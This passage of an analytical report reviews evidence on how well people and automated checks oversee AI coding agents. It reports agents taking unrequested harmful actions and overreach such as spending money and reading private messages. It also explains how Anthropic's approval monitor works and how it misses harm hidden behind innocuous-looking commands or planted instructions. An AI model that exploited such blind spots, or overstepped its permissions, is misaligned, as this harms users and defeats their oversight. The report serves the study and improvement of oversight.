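| Long comments | +9% |
| Share of changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
| Share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at a change | +1.0% |
| Time from first submission to completion | +0.45% |

This resembles the deliberate friction that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and it took very little time. Meta concentrated on one change in twenty, so it didn't interrupt authors and reviewers over the rest. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the additional reviewer from that of the warning message. Authors may have improved their code because of a reviewer's comments or to avoid the message.

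The higher rate of abandonment is also ambiguous. Some authors may have dropped dangerous changes, which would raise the catch rate, while others may have dropped sound ones, which would raise the false alarm rate. A lower risk score does not guarantee safer code either. The model's score depends on a change's written description as well as its code, so a clearer description might lower the score without removing a bug. Paraspatki and colleagues describe their results as proxies for review quality and do not report whether the changes caused fewer incidents.

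A second trial came closer to testing whether it matters how well reviewers know the work. Engineers had complained that the recommended reviewers were often not the best people for the job. The existing system had learned to predict who would respond, so the researchers built one that gave more weight to experience with the relevant files and with the author's work. They compared the two systems on 5,372 of the riskiest changes over two weeks.

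Reviewers chosen by the new system left 9.9% more comments, and total eyeball time (the time reviewers spent looking at changes) rose by 10.8%. But neither the number of comments from all reviewers nor the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold clearly increased. The better-matched reviewers were more involved, as nearby teammates were in Emanuel and colleagues' study of code review. The two-week trial may have been too short to show whether their involvement made the code safer.

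## Controlled experiments on people checking AI agents

Researchers who plant faults themselves can measure what share of them people catch, which Meta's trials could not do. Three experiments in 2026 used this method with people overseeing AI agents. In a fourth that year, researchers gave an agent an opinion and measured how often experts adopted it.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment, where they answered permission prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The software changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran.

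The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of them (89%). The margin of error on the human figure is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

The check is a language model that reads the user's messages and the command the agent wants to run. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from it so a plausible excuse cannot sway the decision. It also hides the files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can plant instructions there. A blocked agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

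Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

These testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Requiring both the check and the tester to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

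### Whether the testers got tired

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this, since food inspectors also found less after hours of work, but the testers who saw a late swap may have differed from those who saw an early one. Anthropic does not report how the software chose when to make the swap.

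Suppose 60% of testers read carefully and refuse 25% of dangerous commands, while the other 40% click through quickly and refuse 5%. A swap early in the session reaches both groups, who refuse 17% on average. If only the fast clickers get through 50 prompts before the session ends, a late swap reaches only them, and the refusal rate falls to 5% even though nobody has become tired.

Choosing the time of the swap at random would solve this problem only if every session was long enough to include a late swap. The check blocked commands at much the same rate throughout, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise, but the testers who saw early and late commands may still have differed.

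Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain few of the misses. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start of a session. If everyone had kept refusing dangerous commands at the early rate, testers would have caught 17% of them overall instead of 13.6%.

### Why fresh testers missed so much

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. In the effort model, an overseer who bears no loss approves without looking. Some testers may also have reasoned that a command could do no harm in a test environment. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this could have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to predict from their behavior how an engineer would treat a command that could damage a live database.

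Their skill is also uncertain. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "paid developers" in a chart caption, but does not report how well they could read commands.

Dangerous commands were also rare, with only one in each session. Psychologists have studied the difficulty of spotting rare targets in images like those from airport baggage scanners. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner on each image when targets were rare.

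In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching for rare targets missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms, so part of the problem was that they had become reluctant to report a target. Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made them more willing to report one afterwards, which is a reason to expect planted test cases to help overseers. But reading a command is different from scanning an image, and Wolfe's searchers still found 70% of the rarest targets, so rarity alone probably does not explain a catch rate of 13.6%.

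Reliable AI may make people less careful too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Some received recommendations from an AI, whose quality Dell'Acqua randomly varied. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI. Athey and colleagues' model predicts this. The experiment varied the quality of the AI, not the cost of checking it, but the result could help explain why Anthropic's testers missed a dangerous command after a run of harmless ones.

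Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these explanations because every tester worked under the same conditions. No group had fewer prompts, slower prompts or more to lose. The experiment therefore measures how poorly people checked under those conditions, but not how much better they would have done if checking had been easier.

Anthropic also does not report the testers' false alarm rate, which is needed to judge their performance. People who refused 13.6% of all commands at random would have achieved the same catch rate. The testers are unlikely to have done this, since Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of prompts in ordinary work, but they may have behaved differently in the test. The missing details matter more because Anthropic was about to make the check its default setting and published the results to support that decision. These objections don't seem large enough to eliminate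 the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they make it risky to apply either figure to other settings.

### How much the automated check misses

The check had done worse on the real oversteps in Anthropic's March 2026 test, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. The August experiment used commands that were clearly dangerous, so the check rarely had to make such fine judgments about consent.

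Anthropic described switching to the check as "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action by hand. The August results are consistent with this, since they suggest only that few people review actions that carefully.

Tests with outside partners found lower miss rates, but against different threats. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. With the check on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models. However, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check, so it had very few successful attacks to prevent.

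Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the check was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. He imagined a software package with instructions to run a program that fetches some files before the tests. The program would also secretly steal data, but the command to run it would look like an ordinary step in setting up a project.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the approval check on a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. In one task, a user asks the agent to update a database with the command "make migrate", which also deletes three tables. With the check, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% without it. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with the check and 19.7% without it.

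These figures are shares of tasks that ended in harm, so they can't be compared directly with the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment, which is the share of dangerous commands that the check missed. Wu and colleagues also ran the check on an OpenAI model rather than an Anthropic one, and tested it against their own system. Even so, a model that sees only the text of a command, like a person who sees only a permission prompt, cannot reliably block harm that the text does not reveal.

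Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses, the system restores the earlier state. Replacing Anthropic's check with this system, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced the share of harmed tasks from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm benchmark.

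A stricter model did not make up for the lack of this information. When Wu and colleagues' approver saw the whole conversation but no report of effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked the command in 61.8% of otherwise identical tasks where the tool was harmless. With the report, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. A similar report might help human overseers by raising *k*, the speed at which they can work out what an action would do, but Wu and colleagues tested only models.

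### Fewer prompts

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, came closer to an experiment on friction. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assistant's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

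Some participants had to approve every action. For others, an automated review let certain actions through and referred the rest to them. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each category, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

| Arrangement | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
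|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The automated review let eight necessary actions through and sent all seven overreach actions to the participant. Comparing participants who had this review with those asked to approve every action therefore comes close to testing the effect of removing harmless prompts. The catch rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the automated review, though it should have been higher if harmless prompts tire or distract people. The difference could easily be chance, since Yan's other comparisons had margins of error of 11 or 12 points.

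People with fewer prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds for those who approved everything. The review may have removed prompts that were quick to answer, so the extra time doesn't necessarily mean people read more carefully. Some may also have relaxed because they knew a model was reviewing the actions.

The result is weak evidence against an effect of friction. Eighteen prompts in less than two and a half minutes may be too few to tire anyone, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so bad requests were common. A developer who answers hundreds of mostly harmless prompts faces a different task. The experiment does show that halving the number of prompts will not necessarily double the attention people give to dangerous ones.

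Yan's participants caught a much larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Plain descriptions of each action, including the amount of money or the recipient, may have helped. Participants who had to approve every action refused only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they did not catch bad actions by refusing everything. Anthropic's account does not report this false alarm rate for its testers.

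One of the seven overreaching actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was not clearly harmful, though, and 88% of the people who had to approve each action allowed it. Leaving out that call raises their catch rate to 68% and the automated-review group's to 60%. Participants also had no more at stake than Anthropic's testers, because the assistant was spending imaginary money.

### Rules that put off the decision

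Yan's participants wrote rules in advance, which could have spared them from making the same decision repeatedly, but they chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 went ahead automatically.

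After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. Sorting explains some of the rules group's high approval rate, because participants who would have refused an action could ban it in advance and never see a prompt. But the 39.6% in the table includes actions that the rules blocked automatically, so sorting cannot explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Writing the rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

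Yan added people to the rules group after the original random assignment, which could have made the groups less comparable. Excluding these people gives a similar result but leaves only 16 in the rules group.

The participants' earlier answers suggest that "ask first" can weaken a limit that people say they want. Participants had judged some of the same actions before the simulated day. When later prompted under an "ask first" rule, they approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked both overreach actions without stopping any necessary work, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask first".

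The rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was too small and uncertain to establish in such a short session. Someone who used the same rules for months would spend less time per decision, because the rules only have to be written once. That person might also approve more overreach as the prompts became familiar, but that is a separate question. Neither Yan nor Anthropic varied how long a request waited for an answer, so their experiments do not measure the effect of review latency.

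### Confident reviewers of faulty code

People who review finished code usually have more time and information than people answering a permission prompt, but they can still miss faults without suspecting it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the tasks the agent produced correct code, in two it produced faulty code that failed the tests supplied with the task, and in two it produced faulty code that passed them. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

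Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence that it met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed one, so a company could not rely on reviewers to report when they were unsure.

In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did some checking beyond the supplied tests. But many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to expose the fault. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would not have revealed this, whereas testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

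In just 35 cases, participants ran a check that could have exposed the fault. In five of those, they saw the evidence but did not realise what it meant. Extra time for review helps only if reviewers can think of the right test and understand its result.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average when they fixed a fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed one. The longer time includes repairing the fault, so the difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have caught the missed faults. Keyboard activity was also a poor guide to success. Participants typed for a smaller share of the task when they succeeded, probably because they were reading or thinking.

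Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. These results fit the effort model, in which knowledge of the work raises the catch rate, and people can use agents often without gaining that knowledge.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. The share of hidden faults participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, while their confidence barely changed. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but they interpreted the evidence better and appeared to choose better tests. The improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

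Seeing an agent fail may also make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent's previous attempt had visibly failed, compared with 1 of 11 when a correct attempt came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because those 11 cases came from only six people. If the effect fades this quickly, occasional planted test cases might measure an overseer's catch rate without raising it much.

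Delegating more work to the agent may add to the problem. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. Because participants chose how much to delegate, the less capable ones may have delegated more, which would produce the same pattern even if delegation itself did no harm.

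### Experts who adopted the agent's opinion

People who work alongside an agent should know things that a later reviewer doesn't. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that experts who work this way still make the important decisions themselves. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in inferring cause and effect from data.

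The specialists used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. This involved four decisions, each with two defensible answers. One was whether to measure farms' success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, and the specialists did not know that the researchers had assigned its opinion.

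Participants agreed with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored it. The agent's opinion also made them 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken, so the agreement did not come only from people with no view of their own. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance.

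*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. This is a real weakness, because registering a plan beforehand prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The weakness matters more for the borderline findings than for the 86%, which is too far from half for a minor change in the analysis to explain.

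Both answers in this trial were defensible, so agreeing with the agent was not a mistake. A specialist with limited time could sensibly accept a good argument for either one, especially when no real farmers would suffer. The trial therefore does not measure how often specialists catch an agent's errors, or show that they would have accepted a bad argument. It also had no group that worked at a greater distance from the agent, so it cannot measure whether closeness made the specialists more or less independent. It does show that people can be closely involved in the work and still let the agent settle most of the choices.

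A manager who read the specialists' explanations would probably have taken them for independent human judgments. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users write down their own view before seeing the agent's. This would at least leave a record of when users changed their minds, but it might not stop them from doing so, given how often these specialists changed theirs.

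## Usage records from deployed AI agents

Experiments on overseers are short, and the participants rarely have a stake in the outcome. Usage records cover people working on their own projects, often for months, and show what they do when checking becomes a nuisance. But the records rarely show which approved actions were harmful, because researchers did not plant the faults as they would in an experiment.

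### Prompts, plans and sessions without prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. They may click through prompts by reflex, or most prompts may be harmless. Plans may also be worth more attention. Suppose one plan in four is based on a misunderstanding of the task, and each misunderstanding would waste $300 of work. The expected loss is $75 per plan, compared with $1 for a prompt that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1,000 of harm. With the recognition speed and cost of time used earlier for the effort model, the overseer should study the plan for 105 seconds and the prompt for 18. Users seem to see planning as their part of the job. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, from October 2025 to April 2026, people made most of the planning decisions and left most execution decisions to the agent.

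Many people make the small effort needed to get rid of prompts, which is clearer evidence that they find them burdensome. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. About 62% of users had either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

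Many of these rules allow far more than they appear to. For example, a rule that permits any Python command lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% have rules nearly as broad, but it does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules.

Friction therefore seems to affect whether people check an agent's actions at all, as well as how carefully they check. This doesn't show that more harm results, because a developer might switch approval prompts off only inside a disposable copy of a project, where the agent can't damage anything valuable.

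With these settings, the 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see. It excludes the most impatient users and many of the safest commands, so the rate would probably be even higher if every user saw every prompt. People also refuse less than 3% of the agent's actions, because some actions run without a prompt. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and all sessions contain equally many actions, people refuse at most 2.25% of actions.

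### What experienced users do

People who switch off prompts can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined both habits among people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.)

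Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight has not weakened and may be better targeted.

The reasons for the interruptions partly support this reading. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself categorized, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But some users stopped the agent because they had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves, so counting every interruption as a caught mistake would overstate how many mistakes users catch.

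Interruptions per turn are also an imperfect measure of vigilance. If experienced users set tasks that take twice as long, their 9% rate per turn means fewer interruptions per minute of the agent's work than a beginner's 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would require more human input anyway. Approval prompts were on by default at the time, so some of the growth in auto-approval may have come from people gradually finding a setting they had always wanted.

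Selection is a bigger problem. Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Few casual users do that. Suppose a fifth of new users are full-time developers who auto-approve 45% of their sessions from the first day, and the rest are casual users who auto-approve 14%. New users as a whole then auto-approve about 20% of sessions. If only the full-time developers reach 750 sessions, the rate at that point is 45%, even though nobody has changed their habits.

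The increase in interruptions could arise in the same way. Comparing the same users with their own earlier records, as Frakes and Wasserman did with patent examiners, would show how much they change between their first session and their 750th. It would not show whether they were right to relax their oversight.

Even well-chosen interruptions work only when the user can undo what the agent has already done. That may usually be possible, because only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by other companies' agents, which use its models through its public API. But the rare irreversible actions include much of the most serious harm, and an interruption would probably come too late to prevent it.

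The same data suggest that people check less when a task has more steps. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People may check less on long tasks because approving every step becomes impractical, but Anthropic notes that complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

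### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Approvals and interruptions do not show how much harm resulted, so Anthropic took the flagged sessions it had graded for severity and had a model rate how explicitly the user had asked for each action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

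The comparison is hard to interpret because users chose which arrangement to work under. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses the automated check but verifies each action by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same precaution. If many users do this, manual sessions contain more of the work in which a serious accident is possible, so they would look worse even if people checked well.

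Other differences could favour manual approval. Vorwerck reports that the agent works nine times as long between interruptions under the automated check as it did under the old default, which could give it more chances to do damage before a session ends.

This comparison also depends on how the safety systems flagged sessions, unlike the experiment with 1,053 testers, where people and the check faced the same commands. Suppose there are a million manual sessions and a million with the check. The systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and 3,000 of those with the check, of which 72 do. These shares match Anthropic's 6.3% and 2.4%, yet the sessions with the check produced more harm. This could happen if the systems also flag sessions in which the check blocked a dangerous command, since those would add many harmless cases to the total. Anthropic does not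 report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so we can't convert its figures into the risk of an ordinary session.

It is also unclear how often a person approved the harmful action. Because so many users had broad rules for skipping prompts, some harmful actions in "manual" sessions may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. Anthropic's automated check ignores the broadest of these rules, so part of the gap could arise because a model reviewed the kinds of actions that no one was asked to approve in manual sessions.

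The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested. Live infrastructure should matter most for the gravest harm, so this makes it harder to attribute the result to live infrastructure alone. It does not resolve the flagging problem. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The comparison gives a reason to doubt that manual approval, as people practise it, prevents more serious harm than the check does, but it is much too weak to show that the check cuts harm by more than half.

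### Reviewers who approve more over time

Public code projects keep a lasting record of who reviewed what, unlike prompts, which stop appearing in the record once a user switches them off. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used such records from 2025 to test whether reviewers go easier on AI agents as they get used to them. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, totalling 11,429 reviews over about seven months. All the projects were reasonably popular on GitHub, a website where developers share code.

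The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% did not change. The shift was larger when the researchers pooled everyone's reviews, ordered them by the reviewer's experience and compared the first tenth with the last.

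| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without deciding | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Comparing the halves is safer, because the last tenth may contain a larger share of reviews by the busiest reviewers. Most of the extra approvals in the table replaced comment-only reviews rather than requests for changes. A reviewer who comments twice on a pull request before approving it has an approval rate of 33%, while one who comments once has a rate of 50%. The approval rate can therefore rise because pull requests need fewer rounds of discussion, even if reviewers eventually approve the same ones.

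Approval rates rose for agents' code but not for human-written code, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% compared with 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. Agents' pull requests did not get smaller over the period, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in their approval rate.

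However, size is only a rough guide to difficulty. If developers increasingly gave agents the easier jobs and kept the harder ones, approval would rise for agents' code and fall for human-written code even if reviewers behaved the same way. Too few people had enough reviews to compare how the same person treated both kinds of code, so the comparison is between groups of reviewers. There were also few reviews of human-written code at the end of the period, with only 207 in July.

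Another possibility is that the agents improved. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025. To separate the effect of reviewers' experience from that of time, Yu and colleagues estimated both for each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and barely changed with the date. However, the two effects are difficult to tell apart because experience and date rise together, and the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews. The researchers also measured time in days, so a small effect per day could become large over several months.

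Yu and colleagues also compared agents. Approval rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot. It rose less for Devin and Codex, two other coding agents, and those increases could have been due to chance. Approval fell slightly for Cursor, but the data covered only 18 reviewers. Among people who had reviewed several agents, approval rose by around nine points each for Copilot, Devin and Codex. The researchers take this as a hint that the change comes from the reviewers rather than from any one agent's code. The same pattern would also appear if all three agents were improving at a similar pace.

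The researchers think reflexive approval is the most likely explanation, mainly because comments became rarer. They reason that reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. But the effort model predicts that a sensible overseer checks less when faults become less common. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Careless approval would explain this, but better code would explain it equally well, because reviewers have less to say about code that works.

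The median time between opening a pull request and receiving a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, although many people would expect rubber-stamp reviews to come faster. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests were waiting longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. The records don't measure reading time, though, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may have started submitting work at different hours.

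Yu and colleagues admit that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and that higher approval would be reasonable if it had. The study therefore shows that reviewers' behavior changed, but not whether they caught a smaller share of the faults.

### Twice the output and no rise in reverts

If reviewers were letting many more faults through, some should surface after release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* looked for such faults at the company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which met the target. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

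The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed grew from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests than before, but because the total had roughly tripled, the number they commented on rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

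Even so, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week or two after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they fit several explanations: the missing human reviews might have caught few faults anyway, the AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, or the agents may have written better code.

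Reverts are a weak test for faults, partly because redesigns and routine maintenance can also prompt them. Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. A team with a fast coding agent may prefer repairing a fault to undoing the whole change. The researchers estimate that, at the levels of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old bugs or new ones.

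Although the share of changes that were reverted fell, reverts per developer grew by an estimated 1.4 times, so the company was undoing more changes than before. The total matters as well as the rate to a principal who bears the consequences of each failure.

The company's records are also some evidence against the idea that people become careless about agents' code in particular. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments than others. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval and merging, without going through more rounds of revision. The comparison is only a correlation, because the company may have been more likely to label safer or more complicated changes as AI-written.

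Reviewers have also been commenting less on human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. A general shortage of reviewers' time could explain both declines, but growing familiarity with agents does not readily explain the second. However, some of the code with no detectable AI use may still have been AI-written, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

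Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the human-written pull requests in those records throughout the period. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The gap therefore seems to come from a small number of prolific contributors whose work often goes unreviewed. A company worried about unreviewed code might do better to look at who submits the most than to remind every reviewer to be careful.

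### Agents that wait for people

Long waits are another sign that people can't keep up. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company, where agents had come to work six hours for every hour an employee worked.

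The 80% figure depends heavily on what counts as waiting. An agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next message at nine the next morning has been idle for 15 hours, but nobody was late in answering it. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not say whether the figure includes nights.

SyFI's *TraceLab*, an independent University of Washington project, publishes logs from Claude Code and Codex. It counts as idle all the time between the last recorded event in a session and the user's next message, including nights and weekends. By that measure, Claude Code sessions were idle about 90% of the time and Codex sessions about 94%. Yet the median wait was only 86 seconds, and roughly 95% of waits ended within an hour. Most of the idle time came from sessions people left open for hours or days, in one case for a month.

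Excluding waits longer than an hour reduces the idle share to about 51% for Claude Code and 58% for Codex. If Anthropic's employees left sessions open in the same pattern, and the company counted those gaps, its 80% figure would fall to about a third.

Sessions can also be idle while the overseer is fully occupied. Suppose an agent works for six minutes and then needs six minutes of a person's attention. With one session open, the agent is idle half the time. With five open, the person works without a break but can handle only ten requests an hour. Each request lets an agent work for six more minutes, so the agents work for 60 of a possible 300 minutes and are idle 80% of the time.

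An idle agent may not cost its principal much. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the workforce study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent does no harm while it waits, and a person who answers slowly may be reviewing the request carefully. The danger is that waiting gives people a reason to turn off approval prompts or approve requests without reading them.

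These figures also give little information about how long people take to answer permission prompts. SyFI's measure of waiting ends when the user sends a message, and clicking "approve" doesn't count as one. For the Claude Code records, *TraceLab* (2026), the project's accompanying paper, measures a command's running time from when the agent calls it to when the result comes back, which probably includes any wait for approval.

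Reading time is a more basic constraint. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein explains that the estimate converts the agents' output into words and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week of an employee's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
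|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

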